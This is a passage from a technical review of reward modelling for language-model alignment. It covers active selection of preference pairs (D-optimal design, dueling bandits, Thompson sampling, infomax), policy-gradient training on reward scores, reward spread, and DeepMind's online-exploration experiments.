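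Each round starts with 500 random prompts that have ten responses each, which makes 22,500 possible pairs. The algorithm considers 20,000 of them, sends between 125 and 1,000 for labelling and retrains the whole MLP. Finding the best set exactly would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues start with all the pairs included, calculate how much a small change in each pair's weight would change the determinant, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This method scores pairs one at a time, so it can select several that add nearly the same information. That may be one reason small batches with frequent retraining worked better.

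They compared eight methods on two datasets and three language models, with gold reward models as judges. One alternative picked the pairs whose results were hardest to predict, another picked those with the largest predicted gap in reward, and a third considered only how widely the embeddings were spread. D-optimal design, with or without counting the information from earlier rounds, ranked responses more accurately, selected better ones in best-of-500, and gave results that varied less between runs. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped every method, especially the one that picked unpredictable pairs.

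The method measures uncertainty only in the last layer's weights, so comparing two responses with nearly the same last-layer vector appears uninformative, even if retraining the lower layers would separate them. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers have not fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models.

### Uncertainty in neural reward models

For a neural reward model, the plausible weights no longer form an ellipsoid. Very different weights can fit the comparisons equally well, and no formula gives the highest score that any of them would assign to a response. Methods for neural networks therefore approximate the confidence set or replace it with a sample of plausible reward functions.

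One approximation uses gradients. If a network is wide enough, training changes each weight so little that the score is almost linear in those changes:

h(x, y; θ) ≈ h(x, y; θ₀) + g(x, y) · (θ − θ₀)

Here h is the network's score, θ₀ holds its starting weights and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The gradient can then serve as the embedding in the linear formulas. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses these gradients to choose pairs. The first response has the highest score, and the second has the highest sum of score and uncertainty. The uncertainty depends on how much the second response's gradient differs from the first's in directions that past comparisons haven't covered.

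Their regret bound grows roughly as D√T/κ, where D is the effective dimension:

D = log det((κ/λ)H + identity matrix)

H is the sum of the outer products of gradient differences over all possible pairs in all rounds, and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. If the gradients vary mainly along a few directions, D can be much smaller than the number of weights. The bound is useful only if D grows more slowly than √T, and the proof requires the network's width to grow with a power of T.

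The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, much narrower than the theory assumes. Inputs had five components, each round offered five options, and the true rewards were simple functions such as the square of a weighted sum. The neural methods had much lower regret than linear ones, which can't represent these functions. At the scale of a reward model, the method needs a lot of memory and computation. For the MLP with 590,593 parameters described earlier, the full matrix of gradient products would have about 350 billion entries.

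*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to paid annotation. Its algorithm also chooses the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses. The paper bounds how far the final policy can fall short on its worst prompt, and this bound shrinks roughly as √(D/T). Four times as many labels would halve it if D stayed the same. The evidence again comes from synthetic functions, three in this case. The optimistic version had the lowest average shortfall on all three and the smallest worst-case shortfall on two.

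Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does not need an upper limit. The agent draws one plausible reward function at random and picks the response that this function scores highest. Early on, the plausible functions differ widely, so the agent tries many kinds of response. As data accumulates, the functions converge and the agent settles on good responses.

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested this on content moderation, with single actions and numerical rewards instead of duels. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters decided whether to publish each comment. The reward was 1 for publishing a harmless comment, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for withholding any comment. Publishing therefore has the higher expected reward when the chance of toxicity is below one in three, but withholding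 a comment gives the agent no information about whether it was toxic.

A greedy agent, which always took the action with the higher predicted reward, sometimes got stuck on the worse action. Thompson sampling generally had lower regret on four datasets, although two of its four versions did no better than the greedy agent on film reviews. The version that did best on every dataset sampled only the last layer's weights, using a Gaussian approximation to their uncertainty. This supports Shen and colleagues' decision to concentrate on the last layer. The result also held for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on the one dataset tested.

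An epistemic neural network takes an extra input z, called the epistemic index, and outputs a score r(x, y | z). Each value of z gives one plausible reward function, so Thompson sampling only requires drawing z at random. The simplest version is an ensemble in which z selects a member. For a large model, an epinet takes less compute. It uses a small network that takes the embedding and a random vector z as input, and adds that network's output to the main network's prediction. In the moderation experiments, an epinet came second, behind last-layer sampling.

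### DeepMind's comparison of four rules

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested how much the choice of pairs matters for best-of-n. In each round, the agent received 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and chose two responses to each. A simulated judge voted on each pair, and the agent updated its reward model. The language model, Gemini Nano, did not change.

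The reward models used Gemini Nano's frozen last-layer embeddings. One kind was a single MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units. The other was an ensemble of ten such MLPs, each penalized for moving away from its own random starting weights so that their predictions would still differ where data was scarce.

The researchers compared four rules for choosing a pair:

- **Passive:** Sample a response from Gemini Nano, then keep sampling until a different one appears. This is the usual practice.
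- **Boltzmann:** Sample 100 candidates and score them with the single MLP. Draw two different ones, each with probability proportional to e^(score/τ). A low temperature τ, which strongly favors high scores, worked best.
- **Infomax:** Sample 100 candidates. For each of the 4,950 pairs, calculate the first response's chance of winning under 30 random draws from the ensemble, and pick the pair for which this chance varies most.
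- **Double Thompson sampling:** Sample 100 candidates. Pick a random ensemble member and take its highest-scoring candidate, then do the same again for the second response. If both draws give the same candidate, repeat the second one up to 30 times before choosing at random.

An invented example with three ensemble members shows how the last two rules differ.

| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
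|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| C | −4.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |

Infomax compares C and D because the members disagree about that pair, giving C a 5%, 95% and 27% chance of winning. But all three members rate both responses below A and B, so the result is unlikely to change which response best-of-n returns. Double Thompson sampling compares A and B, the only candidates that any member ranks first. It also exposes overrated responses, since it is likely to send the judge a candidate that one member scores far too highly.

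Double Thompson sampling gave the highest win rates, averaged over five seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting responses that were already unlikely to be the best. Boltzmann sampling was the best rule Dwaracherla and colleagues found for a single MLP, but it was clearly worse than double Thompson sampling.

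The tenfold saving applies to labels, not computation. Collecting 3,000 labels with 100 candidates each requires generating 300,000 responses, while 30,000 passive comparisons require about 60,000. The ratio can also exaggerate the difference in quality, because once the win rates level off, matching even a slightly better method takes many more labels.

The setup may have hurt passive sampling because every agent trained on only its latest 3,200 comparisons. After 3,000 labels, the double Thompson agent could still train on all its data, but after 30,000, the passive agent had discarded almost nine tenths of its comparisons and kept only what its weights had already learned from them.

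The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the reward model either, since Boltzmann sampling used one MLP and double Thompson sampling used ten. Averaging ten networks can improve selection by itself. But infomax also used the ensemble, so the large gap between infomax and double Thompson sampling must come mostly from the choice of pairs.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the advantage could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. They are extrapolating from curves that stop at 40,000 labels and that they call inconclusive. They expect larger gains from also training the backbone, which DeepMind's 2026 study did.

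### Predicting several votes at once

The single MLP and the ensemble predicted individual votes about equally well after 40,000 labels. The ensemble was much better at predicting several votes jointly.

Suppose two reward models each give A a 50% chance of beating B. The first is sure that people are evenly split. The second thinks that A wins either 90% or 10% of the time and considers both equally likely. Their predictions for a single vote are the same, and so is their average loss. For two votes by different people, the first model gives a 25% chance that A wins both. The second gives

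½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 41%

If A wins the first vote, the first model still gives A a 50% chance of winning the next one, but the second model now gives it 82%. The vote is therefore informative only under the second model. A rule for choosing comparisons needs to distinguish these cases so that labels go to pairs whose preference is unknown, not to pairs known to be evenly split.

A single MLP can't make the distinction because it gives each pair one probability and treats the votes as independent. Tests of accuracy or calibration on single votes won't reveal this weakness, so a developer who wants to use a reward model to choose comparisons also has to test its joint predictions. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the joint loss to choose learning rates for both kinds of model.

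They also followed one prompt through training. The simulator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but each agent at some point predicted less than 50%. The ensemble's margin of error still included values above 50%, so the double Thompson agent kept exploring and eventually ranked the pair correctly. The Boltzmann agent never corrected its prediction. This example covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

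### Updating the language model at the same time

In DeepMind's experiment, the candidates always came from the same language model, which limits how good the best candidate can be. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu et al.) introduces SEA, a system that updates the language model after each batch of comparisons.

SEA's reward model has 20 MLP heads on a frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes 20 candidates, and the first response in the pair is the favorite of a randomly chosen head. The second depends on the purpose:

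- **When serving users,** SEA takes the favorite of another randomly chosen head, as in double Thompson sampling.
- **When paying annotators,** it takes the candidate for which the heads disagree most about whether it would beat the first response.

The rule for annotators would still compare A and B in the example above, because all the heads score both of them above C and D. The rule selects for both good responses and information, while infomax selects only for information.

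The new labels then train both the heads and the policy, using DPO or a similar method for the policy. After an initial period, about 30% of the policy's training pairs are labeled by a random head instead of the judge. These labels don't require querying the judge, and they teach the policy to write responses that individual heads rate highly, which gives the selection rules better candidates.

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a budget of 50,000 labels, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the judge. SEA beat passive collection at all three sizes and with all three training methods. Passive collection, which also updated the policy as labels arrived, needed two to five times as many labels to reach the same win rates as SEA. Another active method, APL, clearly beat passive collection at 1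 billion parameters but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion.

The ablation used the smallest policy. Actively choosing pairs improved the results, and adding the free labels improved them further. The variants ranked in the same order when the system also used best-of-n to produce its final answers. A version that, like DeepMind's agent, never updated the policy stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

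A separate test compared the selection rules. The rule for serving users produced the best responses during training, and the rule that considered only uncertainty produced the worst. The annotator rule produced the best final policy, followed by the uncertainty-only rule and then the rule for serving users.

This seems to contradict DeepMind's finding that double Thompson sampling beats infomax, since DeepMind also measured only final performance. The results probably differ because the labels were used differently. DeepMind used its labels to train a reward model to find the best of 100 responses, which requires fine distinctions among good ones. SEA also trained a policy directly on its labels, and Liu and colleagues note that two similarly good responses give DPO a smaller gradient.

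The main SEA experiments used a judge that always chose the response with the higher score. When GPT-4o-mini judged instead, the results were noisier and SEA still did best, but the ranking of the other methods changed. APL learned quickly at first and then fell behind passive collection, while a method called XPO, which had fallen short with the larger policies under the first judge, finished ahead of passive collection. Which rule is second best may therefore depend on the judge.

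### When two good responses make a poor comparison

Double Thompson sampling had its worst result in a larger comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which drew candidate responses from 30 language models of very different quality. An ensemble of MLPs on a frozen backbone chose one pair per prompt, and a large language model graded both responses. The researchers then used the pairs to train a new 8-billion-parameter reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

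| Rule | Reward model, RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Infomax | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the response that one random ensemble member scores highest with the response that another scores lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Both methods favor pairs that differ widely in quality, and both beat random pairs by a wide margin. Double Thompson sampling found good responses but often compared two strong ones, which Melikidze and colleagues argue gave a weaker and noisier training signal.

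The result fits the earlier finding that a comparison is most informative when the responses differ moderately, not when they are almost equal. But it doesn't overturn DeepMind's result, because RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, while DeepMind's agent had to choose among 100 samples from one language model. A reward model trained on many strong pairs may be better at DeepMind's task and worse at RewardBench 2's.

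The number of pairs needed also depended on whether they were used to train a policy or a reward model. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection. Always pairing responses from the same large and small Qwen models worked best for DPO without any judge, but it produced a poor reward model, probably because the pairs were too uniform.

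### From simulated judges to people

Models were the judges in all of these language model experiments with duels, including those that found a tenfold or a two- to fivefold saving. Human judges could make the savings larger or smaller. Human votes are noisy, which makes it more valuable to avoid uninformative comparisons. But people also disagree because their tastes differ, and a reward model that treats this disagreement as uncertainty that more votes could reduce will keep selecting pairs on which no number of votes would produce agreement.

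Choosing comparisons well mainly reduces variance. If every member of an ensemble underrates a good kind of response, perhaps because the frozen embedding omits what makes it good, none will select it, and double Thompson sampling will rarely send it to a judge. Random pairs would sometimes include it, but a head that can't represent the relevant feature couldn't learn much from the votes.

With human judges, a system can also choose whom to ask. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that give each annotator j a reliability βⱼ, so that the chance of preferring A to B becomes

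σ(βⱼ(r(A) − r(B)))

When two responses' true rewards differ by 1, an annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. On a closely matched pair, the first annotator's vote carries about 16 times as much information about the reward as the second's. One method in the survey uses a D-optimal criterion to choose the conversation and the annotator together. However, a person with unusual but consistent tastes can appear unreliable under this formula. Asking such people less often would reduce the variance of the scores but bias them towards the majority.

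## Training the language model on the scores

Best-of-n generates n responses for every request. Policy training does most of this computation in advance, by changing the language model until a single response is likely to score well. The reward model then influences everything the language model writes, including its answers to prompts the reward model never received.

### One step of policy gradient

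For one prompt, the policy writes several responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b from every score and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the average of

(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The difference r − b is the response's advantage. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative advantage.

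The four answers about South Africa's president scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With their average of 0.425 as the baseline, the advantages are 0.275, −0.125, 0.075 and −0.225, so the training step pushes A and C up and B and D down. Best-of-n would have used only the fact that A scored highest. In training, a large error in the gap between B's and D's scores also matters, because it changes how strongly the step pushes each of them down.

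Without a baseline, a step based on one sampled answer would favor that answer whenever its score was positive, even if it was the worst of the four. This effect evens out over many samples. The average of ∇ log π is zero because probabilities sum to one, so subtracting the baseline b makes individual steps less erratic without changing the expected step. The expected step stays exactly the same only if b doesn't depend on the response whose score it is subtracted from. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore use the average score of the other responses, which for A is 0.33.

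PPO accepts some bias in its updates in exchange for lower variance. Ahmadian and colleagues found that, for language models, the more bias they accepted, the lower the final reward. They argue that a pretrained policy already concentrates on a few plausible continuations, so its updates vary little. Plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate. The version with the leave-one-out baseline also beat a method that trains only on the best response in each group and ignores the other scores.

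Unlike best-of-n, training is sensitive to the size of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1, 2 and 30. Best-of-n picks the third response with either model. The advantages are (−1, 0, 1) under the first model and (−10, −9, 19) under the second. With the second model, training pushes the best response up 19 times as hard. It also pushes the middle response down almost as hard as the worst one, whereas with the first model it doesn't push the middle response either way.

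GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and (−0.74, −0.67, 1.41). This removes the difference in overall scale, but the middle response still has an advantage of 0 in the first set and −0.67 in the second.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model may rank responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which slows training. Training is faster when the scores have a wide spread, meaning that one reward model's scores vary widely across the responses the policy is likely to write. This spread is unrelated to the estimation variance discussed in earlier sections, which measures how much the score of a single response would change if the reward model were trained again. High estimation variance makes the training signal less reliable.

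Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability and can adjust each probability separately. If the better answer scores g more than the other, policy gradient takes time proportional to 1/g to raise its probability from 50% to 90%. If the gap is a hundredth as large, training takes 100 times as long, even though the scores still rank the two answers correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

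(spread)^(−1/3)

where the spread is averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. In the example with two answers, shrinking the gap to a hundredth divides the spread by 10,000, so the bound rises about 22-fold, less than the actual slowdown. The proof shows that a narrow spread makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly later.

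They also prove that, when a policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, a perfectly accurate reward model can train it arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response much higher than all the others. With best-of-n, however, no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They built five reward models from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and ones from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the gaps between its scores. All the scores were on a common scale.

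| Reward model | Spread | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the compressed model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on ArmoRM raised it more slowly than training on one of its imitations. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imitations and sometimes fell, so accuracy matters more the longer training lasts.

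After one epoch, the spread correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The negative figure depends heavily on the compressed model, which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy and a narrow spread. Among the five trained models, spread and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so comparing those models can't show which of the two matters more. An average of spread and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

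The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model that can only tell excellent answers from good ones will give nearly equal scores to everything a weak policy writes. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four produced the widest spread for every policy. Training on it raised the score it gave the most, but didn't produce the largest gain in gold score. These results fit Malik and colleagues' finding that the reward models with the highest benchmark scores were among the worst for PPO.

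Multiplying all the scores by ten would widen their spread but wouldn't help much. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of responses, so when the true gradient is tiny, multiplying the scores mostly amplifies sampling noise. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same pattern as before. They suggest sampling more responses per prompt or training the reward model to leave larger margins between scores.

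### When a wrong score helps

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* adds that training can get stuck on mediocre responses. In the simplest case, the push on a response is its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward), so training can favor a common response over a better but rarer one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push on the best response is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as large. The policy comes to write almost nothing but the mediocre response, and the gradient then nearly vanishes.

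If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, the best response would be the only one with a positive advantage, and training would move the language model straight towards it. In best-of-n, the same error would do harm whenever the sample contained the mediocre response but not the best one.

The researchers also tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy could end up learning only the easy one from half points, but could learn both from the stricter reward. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both versions tended to work well. However, a policy that never satisfies both constraints learns nothing from the stricter reward,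 because it gets the same score every time.

### Turning a judge's rankings into rewards

Policy gradient methods need a numerical reward for each response, but many generative reward models only pick the better of two responses. The usual solution is to compare each sampled response with the policy's most predictable one and use the probability that the sampled response wins as its reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this method fails to use much of a generative model's ability to judge responses. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the policies trained with the two models were almost equally good.

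After writing out its reasoning, a judge usually gives a probability close to 0 or 1. In a related model that judged one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Two responses of different quality may then both get about 0.99, and GRPO magnifies any tiny difference between their scores when it divides by the standard deviation.

RRC discards the probabilities and counts wins, using one of two methods. In the first method, the judge compares every pair of the policy's eight responses, which takes 28 comparisons, and each response gets a reward of 0.1 per win. The verdicts may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. An optional extra step removes cycles by settling the most one-sided pairs first and dropping verdicts that conflict with them. In the second method, the judge compares each response with eight fixed responses, called anchors, from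 an earlier version of the policy, and the reward is again 0.1 per win. Because the anchors don't improve as the policy does, a given response keeps the same expected reward throughout training.

The table shows results for a Llama policy that reasons before answering. The policy and the reward models each have 8 billion parameters. Language models judge the responses in the first three tests, which use open-ended requests. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

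| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 7.0 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| SimPO | 31.2 | 7.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 40.4 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
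| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Anchors, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Counting wins improved every score, and extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Using 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgements as RRC, and it reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Counting wins within the group reached 36.4%, and counting wins against anchors reached 35.8%. Training took 8.2 hours with the scalar model, 10.6 with anchors and 13.2 with wins within the group. Anchors are meant to save comparisons, which they do only in larger groups. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, more than twice as many as comparing the responses with one another. With 32 responses, eight anchors take 256 comparisons and the full set of pairs takes 496.

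Win counts within a group probably don't reflect how much better one response is than another, though Wang and colleagues say they do. If the judge is consistent, eight responses always earn 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Scores of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 30) would lead to the same rewards. The method guarantees a wide spread of rewards for every prompt, which should speed up training, but when all eight responses are equally good, that spread is noise. Anchors retain more information, because two similar responses will usually beat the same anchors and earn the same reward.

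The experiments don't include a scalar model whose scores were also converted into ranks, so ranking might help scalar models too. Part of the generative model's remaining advantage may come from the human-written explanations that only it was trained on.

### DeepMind's online training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which DeepMind published in March 2026, combines training the policy with actively choosing which responses to compare. Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. As in DeepMind's 2024 experiment, the feedback was simulated, this time by a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

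After every batch of 64 votes, the system updates the reward model and then the policy. For a response Y compared with Y′, the policy's training signal is

P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant. Leaving out ε, the signal always lies between −½ and ½, so an extreme score can't dominate a step. With scores of 1, 2 and 30, the second response gets a signal of 0.23 against the first, and the third gets 0.5 against the second. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights.

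Asghari and colleagues call ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. They could avoid the collapse by reverting to an earlier version or lowering the learning rate, but both reduced performance. For example, if P is 0.6, an ε of 0.02 would change the signals for the two responses from 0.1 and −0.1 to 0.12 and −0.08, so the policy learns slightly more from good responses than from bad ones.

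A constant of this kind shifts the baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that such a shift makes no difference on average only when the responses are ordinary samples from the current policy. When the responses come from another source, according to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), a lower baseline works like some extra supervised training on them and keeps the policy close to them. DeepMind's responses are not ordinary samples, because the system draws each token from the five most probable ones and then trains partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. This probably explains why the constant works, although neither paper tested DeepMind's system. Making a bad response less probable also doesn't determine which other text becomes more probable, so a policy that learns too much from bad responses can drift towards text that nobody has scored.

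The reward model's main head is an MLP that gives the point estimate and trains together with the backbone. Another 100 pairs of small networks represent uncertainty. Each pair consists of a prior network, which keeps its random starting weights, and a trained network, which learns from the votes without changing the backbone. The system adds the pair's outputs. The 100 predictions converge where there are many votes, because the trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones, but they continue to differ where votes are scarce. All these networks add less than 5% to the reward model's size.

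For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. Under the infomax rule, the system sends the judge whichever of the 120 possible pairs has the most variation among its 100 predictions of P. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

Infomax fell far behind double Thompson sampling in DeepMind's 2024 experiment, where the language model never changed. It may work better when the language model is trained on the scores, because the model stops writing poor responses as it improves, so fewer labels go to pairs of bad candidates. Liu and colleagues likewise found that rules that favor uncertainty produced better final language models than double Thompson sampling.

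This system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline method that used 200,000. The offline method collected all its comparisons on the original policy's responses, trained a reward model on them once and then trained the policy. Two intermediate methods, which chose pairs at random but updated the policy every 400 batches or after every batch, also did much better than the offline one. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from both collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses and choosing which pairs to label.

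Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels. For the offline method, a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as there were training prompts. The prediction also depends strongly on the exponents. Starting from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a 1,000-fold saving at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold.

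The same simulator supplied the votes and judged the final policies, so the results can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the simulator's faults. Other researchers would find it hard to check the result because the paper deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce it.

### Whether a separate reward model is necessary

DPO needs no separate reward model, which saves memory and avoids a second training process. PPO can require four models at once: the policy, its original version, the reward model and a network that predicts future reward.

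Asghari and colleagues tried to update their policy from the votes without a reward model. Their best attempt did somewhat better than the offline method but much worse than online training with a reward model. They don't say which methods they tried, so the result is weak evidence against DPO in particular.

The gap may come from how their system uses the reward model. For each pair that the judge labels, the policy trains on that pair and up to three others that only the reward model has compared, including two from a prompt with no labels. Each label therefore affects the training signal for many responses. Basic DPO learns only from the labelled pairs, and its implicit reward generalizes less well to new wording.

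SEA, the system by Liu and colleagues, updates its policy with DPO or a similar loss but uses a separate ensemble of reward models to choose which pairs to label. Two of its competitors, APL and XPO, explore without a separate reward model. APL chooses pairs by the policy's implicit reward, and XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration. SEA did better than both at all three model sizes. DPO can therefore work well for updating the policy even when a separate reward model is better for deciding what to label.

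A scalar reward model has much less of an advantage when the preference data is fixed. In the *RRC* experiments, SimPO beat reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter scalar model on four of five tests, and reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter one beat SimPO on only three. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues found that policy gradient with a reward model was consistently better than DPO, but their reward model scored fresh responses during training, while DPO used a fixed set of pairs. Liu and colleagues found that DPO learned more from the same number of labels when they were collected on the current policy's responses, so fresh responses may explain part of policy gradient's advantage.

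A separate reward model is most useful when labels are scarce and the policy can keep generating new responses for it to score. But its errors affect the scores of all those responses. If it scores padded answers too highly, every unlabelled pair that includes one will train the policy to pad. New labels will correct this only if the judges themselves don't prefer padding.
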